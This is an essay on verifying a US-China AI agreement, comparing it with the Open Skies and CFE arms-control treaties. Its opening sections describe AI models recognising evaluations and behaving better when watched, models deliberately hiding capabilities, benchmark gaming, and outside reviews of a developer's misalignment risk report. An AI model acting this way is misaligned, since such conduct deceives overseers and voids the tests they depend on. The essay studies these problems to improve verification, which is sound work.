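An AI model, unlike a tank, might behave differently when it is inspected, because the test reaches it as text, and text can contain clues that the situation is artificial. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and the problem persists. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, found signs of it in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its November 2026 system card, a technical report on the model. These findings rest largely on what models write while reasoning, so they miss any model that recognises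 a test but doesn't write that it has. They also don't show that a model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an inspection can greatly understate the harm it does. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 1 of every 200 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If inspectors give it 1,000 test tasks and it recognises them all, they will see no harmful behaviour, although the model would do something seriously harmful about five times in 1,000 real tasks.

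| Share of test tasks the model recognises | Chance that inspectors see nothing harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

At 99 per cent, inspectors would need about 60,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Making the tests look real would help more, for instance by building them from records of actual work, but the developer would then have to share those records.

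A test of ability has the opposite weakness, because a model may fail on purpose or its developer may have trained it to fail. OpenAI is fairly frank about what its own results can support. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects good behaviour or training that taught the model to game the benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that skills used in AI research are also getting harder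 to measure. MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed development. Such an agreement would have to begin with tests that its drafters did not fully trust.

### Certifying the test

Open Skies certification offers a useful precedent. Experts from both countries could test an evaluation together before either country relies on it, as the treaty's parties tested each camera by photographing a striped target.

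The closest thing to a striped target would be a model deliberately trained to hide an ability. One team would build, say, ten models and train five of them to hide a skill at breaking into computers. The other team would run the proposed test without knowing which five. If the test missed two of the five, both governments would learn about its limits without revealing anything about their own best models.

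A test that catches this year's models hiding a skill may miss the next generation, so its certificate would need a short expiry date. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres, by contrast, will still do so next year if its crew looks after it. A model that engineers trained to hide a skill may also be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

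METR's recent work for Anthropic gives some idea of what an outside inspector can learn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, but lists as one limitation that they may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes.

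In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

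Private access clearly helped, because the unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the review relied only on the internal report, so Anthropic had chosen all the evidence. Any conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability also has to be rechecked for each more capable model.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Few governments would accept an inspection report that the inspected rival could veto or redact, even if the rival didn't use that right.

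Giving evaluators more access did not remove the uncertainty. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to read it.

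The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a cooperative company and a reviewer with extensive private data could still disagree about a threshold the company had written itself. Two governments would have more at stake and would probably share less. They could appoint a neutral body to see the evidence and report only its judgement, but each government would then have to accept findings it could not check.

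### Three approaches to verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, discusses how governance goals can become concrete claims that someone can check. Its American, Chinese and European contributors describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The claims in this table are invented, but each suits one approach better than the others.

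| Approach | Claim | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | "Staff did not use the model until its evaluation was finished." | Inspectors interview employees and read internal messages and access logs |
| Proof-based | "The model we registered in May wrote this reply." | The developer supplies a cryptographic proof, as with FlashProve |
| Infrastructure-based | "This data centre ran only registered models last week." | Devices at the site fingerprint each model that the chips load and compare it with the register |

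Oversight is the most mature of these, since METR and others already practise it with companies. It can address vague but important questions, such as whether managers ignored a bad result, but people can lie to inspectors, and inspectors can learn more than they should. A cryptographic proof is much more conclusive, but it can only answer much narrower questions. Devices at the data centre could cover everything that runs there, but someone would have to build, install and certify them first. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

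Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. None of the three can make a bad test informative, because even a perfect proof that the right model took a test doesn't show that it was the right test.

There is also interest in such methods in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants models to be rigorously evaluated before release for abilities such as writing attack code. Dong also says that developers should not be the only ones to hold the records, and favours replicable tests run by third parties.

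### Tests that states won't share

Replicable tests pose a problem when they measure dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in July that sharing approaches to testing AI for the ability to discover new pathogens or evade human control could be one of the most valuable results of talks between the United States and China. It called for this sharing to be "limited and strategic".

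Suppose American scientists write 200 test questions about making pathogens. Good questions reveal which steps are difficult, and the answers explain how to get past them. If China received the whole set, it would also learn what American experts know and what they consider worth guarding. Sharing a realistic hacking test could reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed. A developer that had the questions could train its model to answer them incorrectly, which would make the score worthless.

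The two countries could instead agree on a specification that lists the skills to test, the difficulty, the number of attempts and the method of grading. Each country would then write its own secret questions. To compare their tests, both would run them on the same ten openly available models and exchange only the scores. If the two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, they would probably be measuring something similar. This check is weaker for models much stronger than those ten, and a government could still leave out the hardest questions, on which a strong model's results would count most against it under the treaty.

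Alternatively, one country could test the other's model with its own questions inside the sealed environment. It would register a fingerprint of the questions beforehand, so it could not swap them later. The only output would be a score out of 200, which carries less than eight bits of information. But the tester could slip in questions about, say, a missile programme and learn from the score whether the model had trained on secret documents, so a few experts whom both sides trust would have to read the questions first.

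Tests that use harmless substitutes are the easiest to share. A test could ask a model to plan work on a safe microbe that requires many of the same skills as a dangerous one, or to break into a practice network whose layout changes every time. The result is less direct, since the model might handle the safe microbe well but lack a crucial fact about the dangerous one. Tests of whether a model accepts being shut down contain no weapons knowledge, so governments could exchange those first. They would still have to keep the exact scenarios out of public view, or future models might recognise them from training.

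## Judging a suspected breach and responding to it

Someone has to decide whether a refused flight or a gap in a chip's records is a violation, and how to respond. Under Open Skies, each government decided for itself. The American judgments are the easiest to follow because US law requires a regular report to Congress on how well other countries keep their arms control commitments, and the State Department, which prepares the report, publishes an unclassified version.

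### From concern to violation

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) was the first report in its series to cover Open Skies, whose members were still learning the rules. Russia had taken more than a year to supply the airfield information that American crews needed, and the United States postponed two missions while it waited. In July 2003 Russia turned away an American mission to the airbase at Klin, saying it was unsure whether the aircraft could operate there safely. The State Department concluded that the real reason was that the base couldn't host a crew over a weekend. Russia gave way, and the two sides agreed to avoid weekends where possible. That November Ukraine tried to keep an American-Canadian flight out of hazardous airspace, but relented just before time ran out. The State Department judged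 that Ukraine had not broken the treaty, because the flight had gone ahead.

Its language about Russia became harsher over the years.

| Report | The State Department's judgment of Russia |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Its airfield and airspace information "has not satisfied the requirements" |
| 2010 | Its airspace restrictions from 2004 to 2008 were "not in compliance" |
| 2017 | Its compliance raised "serious" concerns |
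| 2018 | It was in violation |
| 2020 | It was in violation in three respects |

The public reports from 2005 to 2017 never formally found Russia "in violation", but the 2018 report, the first drafted entirely under President Trump, did. Graef (2020), in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance*, attributes the change to politics. Treaty language leaves room for interpretation, so governments can present their preferences as legal requirements. The main facts were not new in 2018, since Russia had imposed both disputed restrictions by 2014.

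But the break in 2018 was less sharp than Graef suggests. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, notes that the reports treat "noncompliance" and "violation" as synonyms. If so, the United States had by 2010 already accused Russia of violating the treaty. The formal charge also came before the 2018 report. According to MEMRI, a Washington research institute, American diplomats told the consultative commission in June 2017 that they had "formally determined" Russia to be in violation. In *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, Sokov (2021) adds that the Obama administration was reportedly close to making the charge in 2016.

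The earlier, milder wording also had critics. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's report "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a clearer one. The mild wording was probably as political as the harsh wording that replaced it. Calling a suspected breach a "concern" allowed Russia to back down without admitting anything, which suited governments that wanted the flights to continue.

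Ford's case against Russia is that its violations persisted. Every report from 2014 to 2019 listed restrictions that the treaty did not permit. Russia lifted some of them but kept two, and in 2019 it added a third violation by refusing the flight over its military exercise. The argument is fairly strong, since no other party accepted Russia's reasoning about the Georgian border.

A more alarming charge had much less support. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal, he said that Russia appeared to use Open Skies pictures to target infrastructure with precision missiles. Ford acknowledges that no compliance report had listed this as a violation, or even assessed whether Russia followed the rule that parties may use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes. So this charge, unlike all the others, had never gone through the government's compliance review. Graef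 considers it far-fetched, given the limits on how sharp the pictures could be.

Russia's main reply was that the United States acted as its own judge. In its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the reports dealt mostly with other countries and always cleared the United States. The complaint has some merit. Graef notes that the United States opened all its island territories to observation only in 2016, after repeated Russian requests.

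Russia's legal argument was weaker. Its ambassador in London, Andrei Kelin, defended the Kaliningrad limit in RUSI's *Open Skies Clouded by Sham and Ambiguity* by citing Annex E of the treaty and a 2004 commission decision. Annex E does allow a separate limit for detached territory, but only, as Graef explains, if the territory is more than 600 kilometres from the mainland or farther from the airfield than 35 per cent of the maximum flight distance. For flights from Kubinka, that is 1,925 kilometres, and Kaliningrad is only about 1,000 kilometres away.

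### Why the commission could not decide

The Open Skies Consultative Commission acted by consensus, so it could not rule against any member, including Russia and the United States, without that member's consent. Members could discuss a complaint for years, but if the accused state held firm, they could do little more than record their disagreement.

Consensus worked when no party had to give up much. Before the treaty entered into force, Russia and Ukraine had shortened the maximum flight distances from some of their airfields, so observers would have needed more flights to see the same territory. Both offered temporary arrangements while the parties negotiated, and in March 2004 the commission adopted a decision that settled the dispute. Kelin later cited this decision to defend the Kaliningrad limit, and the United States cited it to oppose the limit. A text that some 30 governments must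 all accept is likely to leave room for more than one reading.

The members also resolved several later disputes, including the one over Russia's altitude limit in Chechnya. In June 2017 Russia agreed to stop closing airspace whenever senior officials were in the area. Questions of sovereignty were much harder to resolve. The commission's normal proceedings stopped from January 2011 to July 2013 over a dispute unrelated to Russian or American conduct. Greece insisted on putting Cyprus's membership on the agenda, and Turkey, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, refused.

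Sokov puts more of the blame on Washington, arguing that the United States gave Russia an ultimatum to admit its violations and fix them as instructed, treated Russia's own complaints as artificial, and never used the dispute procedures as the parties had intended. The last criticism seems overstated for Open Skies, where the two countries had settled several disputes by talking, though it is fairer for the years after 2014. But even a patient American negotiator could hardly have settled the dispute about the Georgian border, because one side would have had to change its position on whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia were states.

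### The restrictions of 2017

With the commission deadlocked, the United States put pressure on Russia. In September 2017 it announced a 900-kilometre limit on Russian flights over part of Hawaii, home of the Pacific Fleet. It also stopped waiving certain civil aviation rules for Open Skies flights. According to Davis, Russian crews could no longer stay overnight at two US Air Force bases they had used during missions. The Arms Control Association also mentions restrictions over the missile defence site at Fort Greely in Alaska, though it dates the American response to 2016. American officials said the measures were reversible and complied with the treaty.

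Russia retaliated within weeks. It stopped offering overnight accommodation at three refuelling airfields to missions involving the United States, and abandoned practical arrangements that the two countries had made between 2006 and 2011. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the limits on airbases would begin on 1 January 2018.

For two years the American pressure achieved little. The Georgian dispute prevented regular missions in 2018, so at first there were no flights to restrict. When missions resumed in 2019, crews tested the Kaliningrad limit three times, and Russia enforced it each time. There was some progress on other issues. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators in September 2018 that Russia had resolved one violation and might resolve another, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*.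 But Russia's short-lived offer on the border strip had depended on Georgia, not on anything the United States did.

Meanwhile the restrictions made the treaty harder to carry out. Russia had abandoned arrangements meant to make missions run smoothly, so both countries lost years of practical cooperation. Sokov reports that Russia regarded the loss of rest stops as a danger to its crews. Each government could also now respond to criticism of its own restrictions by pointing to the other's.

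Finding a violation had not obliged Washington to go further. In May 2018, a month after the report that found one, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to a senator that the Open Skies Treaty was still in the country's "best interests". The United States never alleged a material breach, which is a violation serious enough to let other parties suspend or end a treaty, though it had alleged one over the INF Treaty. In a March 2021 note quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Puts Open Skies Withdrawal Process Into Motion*, the State Department conceded that the Open Skies violations were "not of the same magnitude".

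The 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad in February 2020 is evidence that Russia could still change its position. After nearly six years, it had given up the principle that no flight there could exceed its 500-kilometre limit. The extra five kilometres made little practical difference, as the United States thought full coverage required about twice the limit. Graef (2020), in *Goodbye, Open Skies?*, puts the shortfall much lower.

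Russia's motive is uncertain. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the flight a sign of goodwill. Russia may also have been responding belatedly to pressure from the American restrictions, or trying to look reasonable before an American withdrawal that the press had been predicting since the autumn. Sokov thinks the concession came too late to matter. According to Graef, President Trump had already signed an internal memorandum in October 2019 about leaving the treaty, and Washington gave formal notice three months after the flight.

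### How much proof is enough

Everyone agreed on the basic facts of the Kaliningrad dispute, because Russia had announced its limit and applied it openly. The parties disagreed about what the treaty meant and how much the restriction mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for offering little evidence, but that criticism matters less for Open Skies than for secret weapons programmes, because the crews had seen Russia reject their flight plans. When a state cheats in secret, governments must also decide how much doubt about the facts to accept.

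Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that what counts as "adequate" proof is settled politically. Daley illustrates this with the early 1963 negotiations on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspecting suspicious tremors on site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

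Suppose a country has 70 suspicious tremors in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections have a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 68 per cent chance. But seismologists cannot tell whether a 37 per cent risk of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether 68 per cent would satisfy the US Senate. Both answers depend on how much a few undetected tests would matter and how much else the inspectors might learn.

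Technical uncertainty let both opponents and supporters of a test ban argue their case without making anything up. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to dig and the consequences of discovery. The treaty that the governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

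Monitors of AI data centres would face the same choice in setting their alarms. Suppose they make 400 checks a year, and one concerns a real breach. Their method detects 90 per cent of breaches but also flags 2 per cent of innocent cases.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One real breach | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 399 innocent cases | 8 | 391 |

On average there will be about eight false alarms a year and 0.9 real ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is:

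0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 8) ≈ 10%

An alarm from the system is about 90 per cent likely to be false, but a minister who hears that the system is "90 per cent accurate" may well take an alarm as near-proof of guilt. In a year without cheating, every alarm is false. Stricter settings would produce fewer false alarms but miss more breaches.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence from the first and fails for different reasons. Suppose it has the same error rates and the monitors act only when both checks raise an alarm. They will then catch 81 per cent of breaches, with about 0.16 false cases a year, so a double alarm is about 84 per cent likely to be real. But if an unusual, legal computation confuses both the power meter and the network tap, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of a breach.

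### Acting before a training run ends

Daley wants the parties to an AI agreement to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what will follow from it. They could start by separating poor record-keeping from deliberate evasion. The State Department's 2005 report made a similar distinction for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reasoning that a state might break its duties to inspectors by mistake but could not try to build a bomb by accident. A late declaration or a broken sensor at a data centre could be a minor breach, with a deadline for correcting it, while concealing a large training run would be a serious one.

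The response could then become stronger as the evidence does. Daley suggests enhanced inspection and suspending reciprocal market access as possible consequences. The steps below only illustrate this, using the probabilities from the example.

| Evidence | Chance of a real breach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 10% | The operator explains and hands over more records |
| Two independent alarms | 84% | The operator pauses the run and inspectors visit |
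| Inspectors confirm a serious breach | Close to certain | More inspections, and a halt to chip sales |

With these error rates, an innocent operator somewhere in the system would have to pause a run about once every six years, which seems tolerable. None of the steps reduces monitoring, unlike the 2017 restrictions and the NATO members' 2011 decision to stop carrying out the CFE Treaty towards Russia.

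All of this has to happen quickly. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 10,000 chips, the first alarm may come on day 30 if monitors receive records once a month. If the accused state then has 30 days to explain itself and the commission has another 30 to deliberate, the governments reach a decision on the day the run ends. If monitors receive records weekly, the explanation and a second check take three days, and inspectors need two days to arrive, the inspectors could be on site by day 12.

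But on day 12 the developer may not have broken the rule. At this speed the run reaches a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only on day 29, and until then the developer can say that it planned to stop in time. The agreement would therefore have to require registration much earlier. If developers had to register any run before it passed 10²⁴ FLOP, this one would be in breach from day 3, and inspectors would not need to prove the developer's intent.

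Someone must also be willing to ask for the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection doesn't need consensus. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has repeatedly accused Russia of violating it. A country that requests an inspection is publicly accusing another, and it is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

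In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. They propose that, under a multilateral AI treaty, certain anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A trigger might be power use that exceeds what the declared work needs by 5 per cent for three days. Honest operators would sometimes set it off, but that could help, because an inspection is less of an insult when every large operator has had one.

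With automatic triggers, the political argument happens earlier, when the parties choose the settings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that calibration to future work. Agreeing on a number is probably easier before anyone knows who will exceed it. But if the trigger is published, an operator can stay just under the limit, so inspectors would also need to make some random visits.

The trigger also does not settle who judges what the inspectors find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a neutral body, because states find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as politically motivated. In their data on 33 treaties, multilateral agreements used institutional inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones, which nearly always had the parties inspect each other. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a commission that needed consensus would give the accused government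 a veto. The drafters could instead have the agreed response take effect once inspectors from both countries had signed a finding of fact, unless both governments voted to waive it. The accused government could still tell its own inspectors not to sign, so the agreement would also need to name an outside expert to settle the facts within a few days.

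## Revising an agreement as alliances and technology change

The CFE Treaty assigned each party by name to one of two groups and set weapons ceilings for each group. In the text on NTI's website, one group is the NATO members of 1990 and the other is the six Warsaw Pact states. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the treaty entered into force, but the groups remained, so Poland still shared a tank ceiling with Russia when it joined NATO in 1999.

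The first revision was quick. The Soviet successor states had to divide the Soviet share of the ceilings. According to Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia proposed a formula based on land area, borders and population, which would have given it 8,800 tanks and Ukraine 2,800. Ukraine proposed 5,888 for Russia and 4,800 for itself. In May 1992 their leaders settled on 6,400 for Russia and 4,080 for Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments*. Three weeks later, a conference in Oslo added the new states to the treaty. Later revisions took years because the parties no longer agreed on what they wanted to preserve.

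### The flank limits

Norway and Turkey feared that the Soviet Union would take the weapons it withdrew from central Europe and mass them near their borders. Article V therefore limited each group to 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units on the northern and southern edges of the treaty zone, known as the flanks. Soviet generals disliked a rule that restricted movements inside their own country, but in 1990 they regarded the flanks as rear areas. Soviet negotiators persuaded the others to leave the Kiev military district out of the flank zone, but this exemption did not help Russia once Kiev was part of an independent Ukraine.

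After 1991 the North Caucasus worried Russian generals more than any other region. The CFE treaty let Russia keep 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units across its whole flank zone, from the Arctic to the Caucasus. This was about 5 per cent of its total allowance. Two Russian critics whom Wilcox cites complained that Russia could put 15 times as many in tiny Kaliningrad, much closer to NATO. The army also wanted to use existing bases in the North Caucasus for units returning from Eastern Europe. Ukraine, whose Odesa region was also in the flank zone, complained of unreasonable costs.

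Russia began asking for relief from the flank limits in 1993, and the request became urgent when war began in Chechnya in December 1994. According to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), NATO governments rejected some of Russia's claims but accepted that the new borders and the low limit on armoured vehicles raised legitimate questions. Russia still exceeded the flank limits when the deadline for meeting them passed in November 1995.

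On 31 May 1996 all 30 parties agreed on the flank document, which kept the numerical limits for the flank zone but reduced the area they covered. It moved Pskov in the north, and Volgograd, Astrakhan and part of Rostov in the south, into a neighbouring zone with looser limits. In return Russia accepted caps on armoured vehicles in the areas moved, extra inspections and more frequent data reports. Russia had until 31 May 1999 to comply.

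The table shows what Russia could keep within the original boundaries of its flank zone, including weapons in storage. The first row comes from FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* and the last from Militarnyi. The middle row adds the treaty's storage allowance to the numbers that Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, said he needed.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
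|---|---|---|---|
| Original treaty | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Grachev's request | 1,700 | 3,800 | 2,500 |
| Flank document, after May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

Russia got almost exactly the totals it wanted, but it could not put all of the weapons where it wanted them. The compromise kept Russia in the treaty and gave the other parties more information about its forces. It also showed that a state could exceed a limit and then have the map redrawn to accommodate its tanks.

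Some of Russia's neighbours thought the document harmed their interests. It let Russia, with their consent, borrow from their flank quotas and temporarily deploy weapons on their territory. Georgia recorded "very serious concerns", and Moldova pointed out that its neutrality ruled out foreign troops. Both countries already had Russian troops on their soil that they had not managed to remove.

The flank document took effect in 1997, about four years after Russia first complained. Ukraine suspended it in September 2026. The document had removed the Odesa region from the flank zone but capped the weapons there at 400 tanks, 400 armoured combat vehicles and 350 artillery pieces. Graef notes that Ukraine had effectively stopped carrying out the CFE Treaty in 2022, so the suspension probably changed little in practice.

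### National ceilings and host-state consent

After the flank boundary moved, the treaty still divided its members into two groups, and NATO was preparing to admit former Warsaw Pact members. When talks on a broader revision opened in January 1997, Russia wanted a collective cap on NATO and separate national ceilings for everyone else, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. NATO proposed national ceilings for all, and Russia soon gave up on the collective cap. In the NATO-Russia Founding Act of May 1997, a political agreement outside the treaty, Russia obtained a promise that NATO would not rely on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces", but nobody defined "substantial".

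The parties signed the Adapted Treaty in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. It gave each country a national ceiling for the weapons it owned and a territorial ceiling for the ground weapons on its soil, whoever owned them. If a country had a territorial ceiling of 1,700 tanks and kept 1,500 of its own there, its allies could station at most 200 more, apart from temporary deployments. These ceilings let a country change alliances without changing any other country's limits. The flank rule remained only within the Russian and Ukrainian ceilings, and other European states could apply to join the treaty.

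The Adapted Treaty also tightened the rule on foreign forces. To keep forces in another country, a state needed the host's explicit advance consent or a UN Security Council resolution, according to the text in Tractatenblad (2001), the Dutch government's treaty series. In a statement printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), President Clinton said the rule directly addressed the interests of Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan.

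### The Istanbul commitments

Alongside the Adapted Treaty, the parties adopted a Final Act with political promises. Russia promised to close two of its four bases in Georgia by 1 July 2001 and to negotiate over the other two. It also promised to remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001, and a summit declaration added that all its troops would leave Moldova by the end of 2002. Russia missed the Moldovan deadline for troops, and NATO members refused to ratify the Adapted Treaty until it had kept its promises. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine never deposited its ratification documents.

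NATO governments had a good case for waiting to ratify. The White House (1999) had presented the withdrawal agreements as consistent with the new consent rule, and footnotes in the treaty's tables of ceilings referred to promises in the Final Act. Vladislav Chernov, a senior Russian diplomat, insisted that Russia's promises were "purely political" but also called them part of a package forming a single regime. Moldova had never accepted the Russian troops on its territory, and in 1996 Russia had in effect relabelled them as peacekeepers over Moldova's objections. If NATO members had ratified anyway, the consent rule would have started out with a breach that everyone had agreed to overlook. Signing a treaty also doesn't oblige a state to ratify it by any particular date.

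Russia replied that nothing in the treaty's articles required it to leave Georgia or Moldova, and that the remaining issues were for it to settle with them directly. It had also done much of what it promised. In March 2006 it signed an agreement on leaving Georgia, and the American negotiator Daniel Fried acknowledged "considerable progress" there. Russia said its troops in Moldova were peacekeepers and so outside the treaty. If the Istanbul promises did form a package, NATO members had broken their promise to ratify the Adapted Treaty quickly. Meanwhile, Russia remained under the flank limits and the Cold War groups as NATO expanded. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 with no CFE limits, and could not apply to join the Adapted Treaty until NATO members ratified it.

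Neither side was consistent about political promises. In a declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database, evidently Russia's, the "exceptional circumstances" affecting its security include other states' refusal to keep certain promises in the Final Act. Russia also expected NATO to honour the Founding Act. NATO treated Russia's deadlines as conditions but believed its own promise of quick ratification could be postponed.

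NATO members were entitled to wait, and their pressure probably helped to get Russian bases out of Georgia. But their condition made limits for 30 countries depend on a small force in Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova whose status nobody had been able to settle. They could keep waiting because the old treaty had no expiry date and continued to restrict Russia.

### Vienna, June 2007

By 2007, 22 of the 30 CFE parties belonged to NATO, including every former Warsaw Pact member outside the old Soviet Union. Russia called an emergency conference, which met in Vienna from 11 to 15 June, and asked for six things:

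1. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania should join the treaty.
2. NATO members should lower their combined ceilings and holdings to offset the alliance's enlargement.
3. The parties should abolish the flank limits on Russian territory.
4. They should define "substantial combat forces" and show restraint until they had done so.
5. The Adapted Treaty should take effect, at least provisionally, by 1 July 2008.
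6. The parties should set terms for new members and modernise the treaty further.

The second demand rested on the claim that enlargement had taken NATO above the treaty's limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls this claim false, because the limits applied to the treaty's western group, which never included the new members. That is correct under the treaty's text, but it also confirms Russia's underlying complaint that the treaty still counted Polish tanks on Russia's side.

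The third demand conflicted with the fifth, since the Adapted Treaty kept flank limits for Russia. Russia's chief negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, wanted everyone to ratify the treaty first and then renegotiate the flank limits. He called this "an adaptation of the adapted CFE Treaty" (Peuch, *Russia*, Radio Free Europe, 2007).

In a statement for its 22 members, NATO (2007) offered joint work on the remaining Istanbul commitments, another conference that autumn and a review once the Adapted Treaty was in force. It also defended the flank limits. There was some room for a deal on Moldova. *The Russian Roadmap For The CFE Treaty* (Khorunzhy, 2007) reported that the United States had suggested an international peacekeeping force that would include Russians, and that a Russian delegate said Moscow would consider one. But Russia wanted to keep that issue separate, and the conference ended without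 a joint document.

The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *NATO Holds Firmly at Extraordinary CFE Conference with Russia* described the meeting as a potential textbook case of Russian bluster followed by retreat. A month later, President Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty. NATO members offered Russia a fuller package of concessions only after this announcement.

### Weapons outside the five categories

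The CFE parties could add a new model of tank to the treaty's lists without amending it, but adding a new kind of weapon required an amendment. The definition of artillery covered guns, mortars and multiple rocket launchers with a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, regardless of range or accuracy. A rocket launcher counted as one piece whether its rockets flew 30 kilometres or 300, and ground-launched cruise missiles did not count.

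The CFE treaty did not clearly cover drones. It defined a combat aircraft by its wings and weapons and did not mention a pilot, so a large drone that drops bombs and flies home arguably counted. A cheap drone that crashes into its target is closer to a missile and fits none of the treaty's five categories of equipment well.

Russia proposed adding new weapons categories in 1997, but the Adapted Treaty kept the same five, as the reporting forms in the OSCE's Istanbul document show. The Russian military worried mainly about NATO's air and naval power, and NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia deepened that concern. The military wanted territorial ceilings to cover aircraft as well as ground weapons, but the treaty did not extend them to aircraft. NATO had a large advantage in air and naval weapons and little reason to limit them.

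Missiles and drones also weaken the case for geographical zones. Moving tanks back made Europe safer because a tank has to reach the border before it can take part in a surprise attack. A missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres can attack from where it is stored. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE* suggests that states start by disclosing how many such weapons they have and, if possible, where they keep them in peacetime.

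### Who may change an AI threshold

An AI agreement would need revising far more often. Suppose again that training methods become twice as efficient each year. If an amendment took four years, as the flank document did, a training run just under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could by then produce a model that would have needed about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A threshold in the treaty's main text would be badly out of date before anyone could change it. The advantage of putting it there is that a government wanting to loosen it has to defend the change in public, usually before a legislature.

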